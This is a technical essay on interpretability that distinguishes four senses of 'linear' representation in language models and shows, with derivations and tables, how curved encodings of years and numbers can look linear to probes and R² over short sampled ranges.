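# Local linearity and the detection of nonlinear structure in neural network representations

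## What linear means for a neural network's representation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list, called an *activation*, for every token position. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, several thousand in a large model. Training determines how the model fills these lists, and no engineer decides what any entry stands for, so interpretability researchers have to work out afterwards what information an activation holds and in what form. Their most common working assumption is that the form is linear.

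"Linear" can refer to at least four different claims about a representation. The differences between them matter for quantities like numbers, dates and positions on a map, but hardly matter for a property with two values, such as whether a sentence is a question.

### A model that represents a year

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) recorded this vector in Llama 2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, while the model processed the names and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. A string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no date. If the vector at its last token varies systematically with the release year, the model must have supplied the year from what it learned in training.

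The release year is a *feature* of the input. Researchers use this word loosely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses it for any function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not a model represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reserves it for the smallest units into which a network's own representation divides. The broader sense is enough for the release year.

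Averaging the activations of all works from 1950 gives a single point. Doing the same for 1951, 1952 and so on gives a series of points that trace a path through activation space. That path is the *manifold* of the year. Modell's definition requires only that the map from years to points be continuous and never send two years to the same point, so the path may bend and twist. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) likewise describes historical years in language models as a smooth one-dimensional manifold. Individual works scatter around the path because each activation also reflects the artist, the genre and much else. Modell assumes that these contributions add together, an assumption called *superposition*.

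Researchers usually look for such a feature with a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts the year from the activation. They test it on works left out of the fitting and report R², the share of the variance in the years that the predictions explain. Probing leaves the computation unchanged, so it can't show whether the model uses the information. To learn that, researchers have to change the computation, for instance by *steering*, which means adding a scaled vector to the activation and measuring how the output changes.

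### Four claims under one name

Let h(x) be the point on the manifold that corresponds to the year x, for x in some range. A researcher who calls the representation linear may mean any of the following.

- *Straightness*. The manifold is a straight line: h(x) = c + g(x)·v, where c is a fixed point, v a fixed vector and g any continuous increasing function.
- *Even spacing*. Equal steps in the quantity are equal steps along the manifold: ‖h′(x)‖ = k for every x. Here h′(x) is the rate at which the point moves as x grows, and k is a constant.
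- *Linear readability*. A linear function of the activation recovers the quantity: w·h(x) + b = x, for one vector w and one number b that work across the whole range.
- *Proportional response*. The output changes in proportion to a change in the activation: F(h + αu) − F(h) = sα. Here F is everything the network computes after this layer, reduced to one number such as the year it writes. The vector u is the direction of the push, α its size and s a constant.

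If the manifold is both straight and evenly spaced, then h(x) = c + kx·v, where v has length one, and a linear probe can read the year exactly. A probe can also read the year exactly even if the manifold is neither straight nor evenly spaced. Of the four formulas, only the one for proportional response involves the later layers, all of which are contained in F.

### Two constructed examples

The representation h(x) = log(x)·v, for positive x and a vector v of length one, has straightness but not even spacing or linear readability. Every point lies on the line through v, but going from x = 1 to 2 covers a length of 0.69, while going from 101 to 102 covers only 0.01. Equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, cover equal lengths. Linear readability fails because, for any w and b, the probe computes a multiple of log(x) plus a constant, and since the logarithm curves, this equals x at two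 points at most.

But a probe for log(x) would be perfect on the same activations. Readability depends on both the activation and the chosen target, so a poor choice of target can make an orderly representation look nonlinear. For example, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on records of Othello games and, as Bereska and Gavves recount, needed a nonlinear probe to decode the board when they labelled the pieces black and white. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces as the player's own and the opponent's, and a linear probe was enough. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes were 62–75% accurate with the colour labels and 99% accurate at the fourth layer with the new ones.

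If h(x) = (x, x²), the manifold is a parabola, so it is not straight. The activation moves at a rate of √(1 + 4x²) as x changes, which is 1 at x = 0 and about 20 at x = 10, so the activations are not evenly spaced either. The probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 still returns x exactly over any range. At x = 10, the activation is moving in the direction (1, 20), which is 87 degrees from the probe's direction, so a probe can be exact even when it is nearly perpendicular to the activation's movement.

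Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why we should not expect the two directions to agree. Suppose someone multiplies the first coordinate of every activation by ten and adjusts the next layer so that the network still computes the same function. A vector from one activation to another now has a first entry ten times as large, while a probe needs a first entry one tenth as large to give the same readings. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space. Whether points are evenly spaced along a curve also depends on that assumption, because the rescaling stretches some parts of a parabola more than others, whereas it stretches every part of a straight line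 equally.

The parabola also shows that a probe reveals little about how the output responds to changes in the activation. Suppose two networks share the activation (x, x²) for positive x, but one outputs the first coordinate and the other outputs the square root of the second. Both output x on every activation that an input can produce. Steering along the probe's direction by adding 5·(1, 0) to the activation for 10 gives (15, 100), which no value of x produces, since 15 produces (15, 225). The first network then outputs 15, while the second still outputs 10. No probe could have told the two networks apart, because their activations on natural inputs are the same.

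A straight representation also doesn't guarantee that moving along it changes the output linearly. Suppose a network represents x as log(x)·v, where v is a fixed vector, and later layers recover x by taking an exponential. Adding 0.1·v then multiplies the output by about 1.105, so an output of 10 rises by about 1 and an output of 1,000 rises by about 105.

### What experiments on years measure

Modell's release years are a real example of a feature that, like the parabola, is linearly readable but has a curved manifold. Gurnee and Tegmark had already shown on the same data that a linear probe can read the release year. Modell searched more broadly for every function of the year that a linear function of the activation predicts well, choosing the functions and the regression weights at the same time. In this framework the manifold has the form u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + …, where x is the year and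 each independent function f has its own direction u. A straight manifold would yield exactly one term, but Modell found several at layer 16 and checked them on held-out works. After a rotation that makes the top five functions as localised as possible, they approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This could not happen if the manifold were a straight line, because a linear function of the activation could then only keep rising or keep falling with the year, and so could not separate the 1980s from the decades on both sides.

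Modell then added vectors that trace the curve and could shift the year the model gave when completing a prompt about a release date. This is evidence that the model uses the manifold, but not that it responds proportionally along any one direction, because the steering vectors followed the curve.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both straightness and readability in representations of time. To test straightness, it averages activations for each year from 1990 to 2024, in five languages, and takes the difference between each year's average and the next. If most of these differences point the same way, the representation has a stable "forward-in-time" direction. To test readability, it fits a linear regressor that decodes the year. A test of even spacing would need to compare the lengths of the differences. *The Other Mind* (2025) gives a reason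 to doubt that years are evenly spaced. It describes years in early layers as following a logarithmic distance and years in deeper layers as organised around a reference year, with the balance differing between model families. Whether models space numbers in general evenly is still disputed.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests how a representation affects the model's output. It searches for a direction in the residual stream such that transplanting the component along it from one prompt into another switches the verb tense the model chooses. Such a direction exists at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22, and the same search fails in a network with random weights. This is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe could give. But the experiment was not designed to test whether half the change along the direction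 would produce half the effect, because tense is a category and a transplant replaces one value with another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind this work is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 149 new papers that used the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They adopt a distinction between two readings, which they credit to Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*:

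- the strong form: in a given representation space, linear directions represent *all* the features that the network uses;
- the weak form: linear directions represent *some* of them.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is close to irrefutable, as Lee and colleagues complain, since its defender can always reply that the awkward feature was never among the "some". Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and in a later review of the essay came down harder: it should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. (That name stands for the strong form combined with the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand.)

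Neither form settles what it means for a direction to "represent" a feature. Much of the early evidence could not settle it either, because it concerned features with two values. Averaging the activations for each value gives two points, which always lie on a straight line and have only one gap between them, so there is no other gap to compare it with. Only a quantity with many values can separate the claim of straightness from the claim of even spacing.

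Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which the network writes each feature into the activation as a fixed vector multiplied by the feature's value, from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe recover every feature to within a small error. They show that, with m possible features and at most k active in any one text, a nonlinear decoder can recover the features from a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k), while a linear decoder needs a number that grows at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k). A network could therefore store features linearly in a layer too small for linear probes to read them all.

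What counts as a counterexample also depends on the definition. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) takes the hypothesis to mean that all representations are one-dimensional lines. Its counterexamples are features that need several dimensions at once, the best known being circles for the days of the week. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as with latitude and longitude, or that never occur together. Multi-dimensional features that can't be split this way are irreducible. The parabola is irreducible when x is continuous, even though a single number fixes every point on it and a linear probe reads that number.

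Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition, which he had helped to write, conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if the activation for several features together is the sum of their separate activations, and a more intense feature is the same vector scaled up. A multi-dimensional feature can satisfy both conditions. Olah considered linearity much more important than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability methods would need only small changes to handle multi-dimensional features, whereas a failure of addition and scaling would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. The title of the Engels paper later became *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

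The correction is right, but it is awkward to apply to quantities. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which finds no consensus on how to formulate the hypothesis, points out that scaling up a feature that encodes a cosine gives a different cosine, not a stronger version of the same one. The same problem arises with years. If the activation for year x is log(x)·v, doubling it gives the activation for x². Olah's definition can accommodate this only by treating log(x) itself as the intensity, and it then doesn't determine whether the years are evenly spaced or whether a probe can read x.

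Lee and colleagues propose to make the hypothesis testable by tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. A feature is then linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance over that distribution. This is linear readability with its conditions stated. They treat causal use of the representation as a separate claim that needs an intervention to test. The distribution matters as much as the other conditions. In their example, word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test by vector addition, but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

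When the represented quantity is a year, the distribution includes the range of years the researcher happened to sample. The studies above used 1990 to 2024 and 1950 to 2020, but language models are also trained on text about ancient Rome and the Reformation. If a straight line fits the activations well over such a limited range, which of the four claims does the fit support: straightness, even spacing, linear readability or proportional response?

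## How a curved function passes for a straight line over a short range

A good linear fit supports none of the four claims until we know how well a line would fit a curved representation over the same range. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Number Representations in LLMs* that a logarithm can look linear over a small interval, and that this may explain why researchers often assume that language models represent numbers linearly. They didn't calculate the size of the effect. For calendar years, it is so large that a perfectly logarithmic representation of the twentieth century would be almost impossible to tell from a linear one.

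### From Taylor's theorem to R²

Let f(x) be the position of the activation for x along one fixed direction. For the representation log(x)·v, for example, f(x) is log(x). Taylor's theorem concerns functions that are smooth, which here means that they have two continuous derivatives. Around any point m, such a function satisfies

f(x) = f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½f″(z)(x − m)²

for some z between m and x. The first two terms are a straight line, the tangent at m. The last term, the remainder, is everything the tangent leaves out. It shrinks with the square of the distance from m, while the rise of the line shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Halving the range therefore halves the rise and roughly quarters the error. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, calls this perhaps the best reason to fit a line at all, provided that the points lie close enough to m for the nonlinear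 terms to be comparatively negligible.

To turn this into a statement about R², suppose that x is uniform on a range of width h centred on m. (From here on, h is a width and not a point on the manifold.) Write t for x − m. Over a short range f″ barely changes, so f(x) is close to f(m) + f′t + ½f″t², with both derivatives taken at the centre. Since t and t² are uncorrelated on a symmetric range, the best line has slope f′ and can match only the average of the curved term. That leaves two variances to compare:

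- the line accounts for f′²·Var(t) = f′²h²/12;
- the line misses ¼f″²·Var(t²) = f″²h⁴/720, because Var(t²) = h⁴/80 − h⁴/144 = h⁴/180.

When the missed variance is small, its ratio to the explained variance is nearly the unexplained share:

1 − R² ≈ (h·f″/f′)²/60.

The quantity h·f″/f′ is roughly the change in slope from one end of the range to the other, as a fraction of the slope in the middle. The formula squares this quantity and divides it by 60, so even large changes in slope lower R² only slightly. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to h·f″/f′ = 0.77, so the curve is more than twice as steep at one end as at the other. Even at an R² of 0.999, the curve can be 28% steeper at one end than at the other.

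This R² is for predicting f from x, whereas a linear probe predicts x from the activation. With a single direction, the two R² values are equal because both are the squared correlation between f and x. A probe that reads thousands of coordinates scores at least as high on the data it was fitted to.

### A logarithm of the year

For f(x) = log(x), f″/f′ is −1/x, so a straight line fitted over a range of width h and centre m leaves about (h/m)²/60 of the variance unexplained. For the years 1900 to 2000, h is 100 and m is 1950, which gives R² ≈ 0.99996. The root-mean-square error is |f″|h²/√720 in logarithmic units, and dividing by the slope converts this to 0.19 years, or about ten weeks. The error is largest at the two ends of the century, where it is about five months. But if the same line were extended backwards, it would place the year 1000 at roughly 650.

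The table compares the formula with the exact R² for wider ranges, again with evenly spread years and no noise.

| Years sampled | R² from the formula | Exact R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 |
| 1800–2000 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 1000–2000 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| 200–2000 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| 1–2000 | 0.933 | 0.762 |

The formula works well until the largest year is about twice the smallest. Beyond that, it underestimates how far the curve departs from a straight line, because it uses the curvature at the centre of the range and a logarithm bends much more sharply near the low end.

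R² depends only on the ratio of the largest x to the smallest, since multiplying x by a constant just adds a constant to log(x). The numbers from 19 to 20 therefore give the same R² as the years from 1900 to 2000. As the ratio grows, R² settles at 0.75 rather than falling towards zero. The limiting case is x uniform between 0 and 1, where the variance of log(x) is 1, the variance of x is 1/12 and their covariance is 1/4, so R² = (1/4)²/(1/12) = 0.75. A line can therefore explain three quarters of the variance in a logarithm even when x is sampled uniformly over many orders of magnitude.

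Whether a century counts as a short range depends on the curve. The natural length to compare it with is |f′/f″|. For the logarithm of the calendar year, this length equals the year itself, so it is 1950 years at the centre of the range. But there is no obvious reason for a model to measure years from year zero. If it instead represents the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, the length at 1950 is only 75 years, and a straight line fitted to the same sample from 1900 to 2000 has an exact R² of 0.96. *The Other Mind* describes deeper layers as organised around a reference year, which makes this alternative worth considering.

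### Where the samples fall

The fit depends on the spacing of the samples as well as their range. If samples are spread evenly from 1 to 10,000, a straight line fits their logarithms with an R² of 0.75. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each power of ten gets a quarter of the samples, R² drops to 0.51. Even spacing gives the higher R² because it puts 90% of the samples above 1,000, leaving few on the steep part of the curve. As the range widens, R² falls towards zero with logarithmic spacing but never falls below 0.75 with even spacing.

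Experiments differ in how they space the values they test. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied how language models represent numbers using 26 values between 1 and 1,000 that become sparser as they increase: every whole number up to 10, then mostly tens, then hundreds. A straight line fitted to the logarithm at those 26 values has an R² of 0.58. If the values were evenly spaced over the same range, it would be 0.77. Two teams could therefore study the same model over the same range and report quite different degrees of linearity because they spaced their values differently.

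The slope of the fitted line also depends on which part of the curve is sampled. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that, for a given relation between two quantities, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the predictor if and only if the relation is nonlinear. Two studies may therefore seem to contradict each other when they have only sampled different parts of one curve. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, give an example in which the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the sexes differ in how much education they have. An analyst who fits a straight line for each sex will find different slopes and may conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. Similarly, a logarithmic representation of years is nearly twice as steep around 1050 as around 1950, so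 a study of medieval dates and a study of modern ones could appear to have found two different encodings.

### How many samples it takes to detect the bend

Real activations do not lie exactly on a curve. Buja and colleagues split the residuals of a linear fit into *nonlinearity*, the gap between the line and the true curve, and *noise*, the scatter of individual observations around the curve. R² combines the two, so it can improve even as the line becomes a worse description of the curve.

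Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 years, meaning that the activation for an individual work typically differs from the curve by as much as a ten-year change in date would move it. For the logarithm of the year, R² is then about 0.89 over 1900–2000 and 0.97 over 1800–2000, even though the mean squared departure from linearity is seventeen times as large over the wider range. R² is higher for the wider sample only because the years vary more, which makes the noise small by comparison.

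*Why I'm Not a Fan of R-Squared* (2016) fits straight lines to simulated data from a noisy logarithm. For x between 0.99 and 1.01, the line's R² was 0.007, even though it predicted as well as the true curve. For x between 1 and 1,000, it was 0.760, against 0.997 for the true curve. For ranges in between, R² rose to a peak and then fell. Shalizi gives a similar example using a square root with a little noise. Lines fitted to three samples of x, one between 0 and 1, one clustered around 0.5 and one between 2 and 3, had R² values of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. A single line fitted to all three samples had an R² of 0.96, the highest of the four, although it was not a good approximation anywhere in particular.

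For a fixed centre, the formulas above give the highest R² when the variance that the line misses, f″²h⁴/720, equals the variance of the noise. With the logarithm of the year, a centre of 1650 and noise of 10 years, this happens at a width of about 670 years, where R² is 0.995. At that width, the curve departs from the line by as much as the observations scatter, so a dozen or so observations would be enough to detect the bend.

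Over a shorter range it takes far more. The simplest test adds a squared term to the regression and asks whether its coefficient differs from zero. The chance of detecting a real bend depends on the *noncentrality*, the variance that the line misses divided by the variance of the noise, multiplied by the number of observations n:

λ = n·f″²h⁴/(720σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, λ must be about 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)². Because the width enters as a fourth power, doubling the range is worth about sixteen times as many samples.

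For the logarithm of the year with noise of 10 years, the test needs roughly 21,500 observations over 1900–2000 and about 1,300 over 1800–2000. The ratio is slightly above 16 because moving the centre of the range from 1950 to 1900 also makes the curve a little sharper. AlQuabeh and colleagues used a dataset of 1,000 samples to study how two Llama models represent birth years and population sizes. With 1,000 birth years from the twentieth century and this much noise, the test would detect a logarithm only about 9% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. Spreading the same number of birth years over two centuries would raise the detection rate to about 70%.

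Modell's 29,503 works span only 70 years, and on the same assumptions, distinguishing linear from logarithmic spacing over that period would take about 93,000 works. The bends that Modell did find are much sharper than those of a logarithm. A large dataset from a short period can therefore reveal strong curvature without settling whether the overall spacing is linear or logarithmic.

These sample sizes assume that the curve is smooth, that the noise is constant and independent across observations, and that the years are evenly spread. Works by the same artist probably share some noise, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated works. Widening the range may also add noise. AlQuabeh and colleagues attributed the poor ordering of birth years in the smaller of their two models to its unstructured representations of early years. If older dates are noisier, widening the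 range helps less than the fourth-power relationship predicts.

A researcher who can choose the years needs fewer observations by putting half at the centre of the range and a quarter at each end than by spacing them evenly. This makes t² vary as much as possible and cuts the number required for 1900–2000 from 21,500 to about 7,600. However, it provides no data on the years between those three dates.

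### Kinks, steps and ripples

All of this assumes that the curve has no detail much finer than the range. Some plausible representations have such detail, and the formula can be badly wrong for them.

A *kink* is a point where the slope suddenly changes. If the slope doubles at the middle of the range, R² is 0.973 however narrow the range is, because a kink looks the same at every scale. But a range that lies wholly on one side of the kink gives a perfect fit, which doesn't reveal that the slope changes elsewhere. The formula doesn't help here, since f″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist.

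A *step* is a more extreme case. Suppose that a model represents only whether a year falls before or after 1950, with one activation for each case. A line fitted to this step over 1900–2000 still has an R² of 0.75. A logarithm sampled evenly approaches the same R² as the start of the range approaches zero, so a score near 0.75 could come from a representation that compresses large values or from one that has only two values. A sample from 1960–2000 misses the step because the representation is constant over those years. A wide but coarse sample can also miss it, since a jump in 1950 and a steady rise from 1900 to 2000 produce the same data if the samples are a century apart.

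A function can also look straight when it is a line with a small ripple added. Cacioli cites work by Levy and Geva, who found that language models represent each digit of a number on a circle. One coordinate of the last digit's circle would rise and fall once every ten numbers. Suppose that a model's representation adds such a cycle to a straight line, as in f(x) = x + 2·sin(2πx/10). This function decreases for about two years in every decade, but a line still fits it with an R² of 0.998 over 1900–2000 because the ripple is small compared with the total rise of 100. A sample from 1904 to 1906 would look nearly straight but slope the wrong way. A researcher who samples only 1900, 1910, 1920 and so on will find a perfect straight line, because the sine is zero in each of those years. Extending the sample back to the year 1000 in steps of ten would not reveal the ripple either.

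Sixteen of Cacioli's 26 numbers are multiples of ten, so a cycle in the last digit would have the same value at all of them. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if linear, logarithmic and power-law models all fitted the distances between activations poorly, with an R² below 0.20. Together, the three models exceeded 0.68 in every case, so Cacioli never ran the search. The 0.20 threshold was too low to rule out a ripple, which can reverse the order of neighbouring numbers while barely reducing R².

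The test with the squared term would also miss a ripple, because it responds to a single bend across the whole range. It can also mislead about the shape of a curve that it does detect. The statistics blog Data Colada points out that researchers who use it to look for U-shaped relations can conclude that log(x) is U-shaped, although log(x) always increases. Formal lack-of-fit tests can detect more kinds of departure from a straight line, but no test can detect a pattern that is absent from the sampled points.

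A plot is often more informative than either R² or a single test. *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, in NIST's statistics handbook, recommends plotting the residuals against the predictor and looking for systematic structure. When a straight line is fitted to a logarithm, the residuals form a shallow arch, negative at both ends and positive in the middle. With noise of 10 years, the arch for 1900–2000 would be invisible in a plot of individual works, and averaging the works from each year would reveal it only in a very large sample.

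A high R² is therefore weak evidence of linearity unless the range is long relative to |f′/f″|. No one knows that length for the true curve in advance, but a researcher can calculate it for a particular alternative and choose the range accordingly. If the alternative is the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, a few dozen observations across the twentieth century are enough to reveal the curvature. If it is the logarithm of the calendar year, a straight line would fit even noiseless samples going back to the year 1000 with an R² of 0.992, so R² alone would not reveal the curvature.

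## What a linear probe's score does and does not show

The calculations so far followed the activation along one fixed direction. Training a linear probe instead fits a direction using thousands of coordinates, and this freedom means the probe can score well even on clearly curved representations.

### How researchers train a linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image classifiers, fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. A poor score therefore reflects the activations or a shortage of data.

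In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark extended this to continuous quantities. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. Three datasets covered places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered the death years of historical figures since 1000 BC, the release dates that Modell later reused, and the dates of news headlines from 2010 to 2020. For n names, the activations form a matrix A with n rows and d columns, where d is between 4,096 and 8,192. With the true dates or coordinates in Y, the probe is the matrix of weights W that minimises

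‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the *ridge penalty*, which discourages large weights. If λ is too small, the probe fits coincidences among its thousands of coordinates, and if λ is too large, its predictions shrink towards the average. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each candidate value by predicting every training example with a probe fitted to the others. They then measured R² on names not used in training.

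What a probe's score shows also depends on the layer and the target. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe at every layer and found that R² rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. At 60% of the largest model's depth, R² was 0.911 for places in the world, 0.885 for release dates, 0.835 for historical figures and only 0.359 for New York City. Their targets were plain years and coordinates, whereas *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number. A high score for the logarithm supports a different claim from a high score for the number itself.

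### The inference and its premises

A researcher who goes from "the probe scores well" to "the representation is linear" relies on four premises:

- the score reflects the prediction of new cases, not memory of old ones;
- the new cases cover the whole range that the conclusion is about;
- the activation supplies the answer and the probe merely reads it out;
- a linear function can read a quantity only if the manifold is straight and evenly spaced.

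Held-out data is indispensable because a probe can score well on its training data by memorizing the labels. A linear function of d coordinates plus a constant can fit any labels on d + 1 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. In the smallest Llama-2 model, where d is 4,096, a probe could match 4,097 names to arbitrary years without error. Having more names than coordinates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With random labels and no ridge penalty, the expected R² on the training data is d/(n − 1), where n is the number of names. Shuffling the death years of all 37,539 historical figures would therefore still give a training R² of about 0.22 in the largest model, though the same probe would score zero or worse on new names.

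But testing a probe on held-out names protects against memorisation only if those names are independent of the training names. If one song by a band is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the band can date both. The names themselves also contain clues to the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reran the New York probe for the smallest model, reproduced its score (0.218 against the published 0.219), and compared the published scores with those of predictors that used only counts of short character or word sequences in the names. It concluded that the New York scores were not enough to tell whether the probes relied on a map of the city or on such clues.

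### Outside the fitted range

Suppose that a model encodes x as log(x)·v and that someone fits a probe for x on values spread evenly from 100 to 200. With no noise and no penalty, R² is about 0.992, and the typical error is 2.6. The best linear probe predicts 145.4·log(x) − 575.9, which gives:

| True x | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 50 | −7 |
| 100 | 94 |
| 150 | 153 |
| 200 | 195 |
| 500 | 328 |
| 1,000 | 429 |
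| 10,000 | 764 |

Any number of held-out values between 100 and 200 would confirm the 0.992. But on values from 200 to 1,000, the same probe has an R² of −0.79, which is worse than always guessing the average. Its predictions still rise with x, so a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, would be perfect over any range and wouldn't reveal this failure.

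Treating a probe's failure outside its fitted range as a sign of curvature is risky, as a recent study of counting shows. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked chat models how many items a bracketed list contained. A ridge probe trained on lists of 3 to 15 items could usually recover the count, even when the model answered wrongly. On the lists the model got wrong, the probe was right 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The researchers then trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. After rounding, it got none of them right at any layer, and its average prediction stayed near 9.9 whatever the true length.

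A logarithmic encoding would also have produced an accuracy of zero. A linear probe fitted to a purely logarithmic encoding of the counts from 3 to 10 predicts 10.0 for a list of 11 and 11.8 for a list of 15, and none of its predictions from 11 to 15 round to the right number. But those predictions keep rising, while the observed ones stayed flat, so a logarithm alone doesn't explain the result. When Ait Hou and colleagues left only one count between 11 and 14 out of the training data, accuracy on that count exceeded 70%. The activations therefore distinguish longer lists, but along directions that were not apparent from the shorter lists. A manifold that bends after 10 would have this effect, as would separate features for long lists. The ridge penalty also pulls predictions towards the average. Ait Hou and colleagues describe the result as a count axis of bounded resolution and did not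 measure its curvature.

In other cases, something other than curvature is the more likely cause of a probe's failure. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to rate language learners' proficiency from their writing, and performance fell by 37.9% on collections of texts outside the training distribution. The paper attributes the drop to cues such as language and topic, which happened to correlate with proficiency in the training texts. A probe that relies on such a cue fails when the cue changes, even if the range of proficiency stays the same.

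### Reading a number off a curve

The premise about straightness is false, because a linear probe recovers x perfectly from the parabola (x, x²). The logarithm is a stronger counterexample, because bending its manifold *improves* the probe. Suppose the network adds a second direction u and represents x as log(x)·v + log(x)²·u. The manifold, which was a straight line, is now a curve. A linear probe can combine the two terms, and its R² over 100 to 200 rises from 0.992 to about 0.99997. Its prediction for 1,000 improves from 429 to about 697, still far too low. Each further direction gives the probe another function of x to combine.

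A linear probe can score highly even if the manifold isn't connected. Suppose a model has one direction for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, all at right angles, and every work activates only the direction for its decade. The activations then form seven clusters, each equally far from all the others, so their arrangement doesn't place the 1960s between the 1950s and the 1970s. A linear probe can still map each direction to the middle year of its decade. If the works are spread evenly over the 70 years, R² is 1 − 1/49, or 0.98, which is higher than any R² Gurnee and Tegmark obtained for release dates.

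Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves, using countries rather than decades. If a model represents only which country a place is in, a probe can still learn the geography from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. To test for this, they left out one country, century or decade at a time and asked the probe to place its members. The error for each entity was the share of entities whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the decade raised this error from 0.105 to 0.122 for release dates, and leaving out the century raised it from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures. With seven unrelated clusters, the error would have been much higher, because a probe has no basis for placing a cluster it wasn't trained on.

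For places in the world, the error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the countries left out of its training in roughly the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert the map's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of categories whose boundaries don't follow countries or decades could also pass the test. A smooth curve could pass too, since most of the missing centuries and decades had training data on both sides.

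Another of their checks is at least as consistent with a curve as with a line. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to reduce the activations to a few directions, and trained probes on those alone. As they added directions, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². In their reading, a few directions contain the order of the dates, and the probe needs more to convert the model's coordinates into years. An unevenly spaced or bent manifold would produce the same pattern, because one direction would be enough to put the years in order and further directions would correct the spacing. Other explanations are possible, because the first few directions also separated songs from films and books.

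### Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one

The usual check on linearity is to train a second probe that can learn nonlinear functions, generally a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) give the common interpretation that a large gap between the two probes' scores suggests a nonlinear representation, while a good linear score suggests a linear one.

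A gap that persists on held-out data shows that some nonlinear function predicts the chosen target better than the fitted linear probe does and, if the linear probe had enough data, better than any linear function could. It does not show whether the manifold is curved. A gap for x can occur when the representation is straight, as with log(x)·v, and can be absent when it is curved, as with the parabola.

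The absence of a gap proves less, especially over a short range. For the logarithm between 100 and 200, even a perfect nonlinear probe could raise R² by only 0.008, and for calendar years from 1900 to 2000 by only 0.00004. The comparison is rarely that precise. Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes had 256 artificial neurons of a type called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their results for the smallest and largest models included:

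| Model and dataset | Linear R² | MLP R² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, world | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| Llama-2-7b, headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-70b, world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Llama-2-70b, New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Llama-2-70b, historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |

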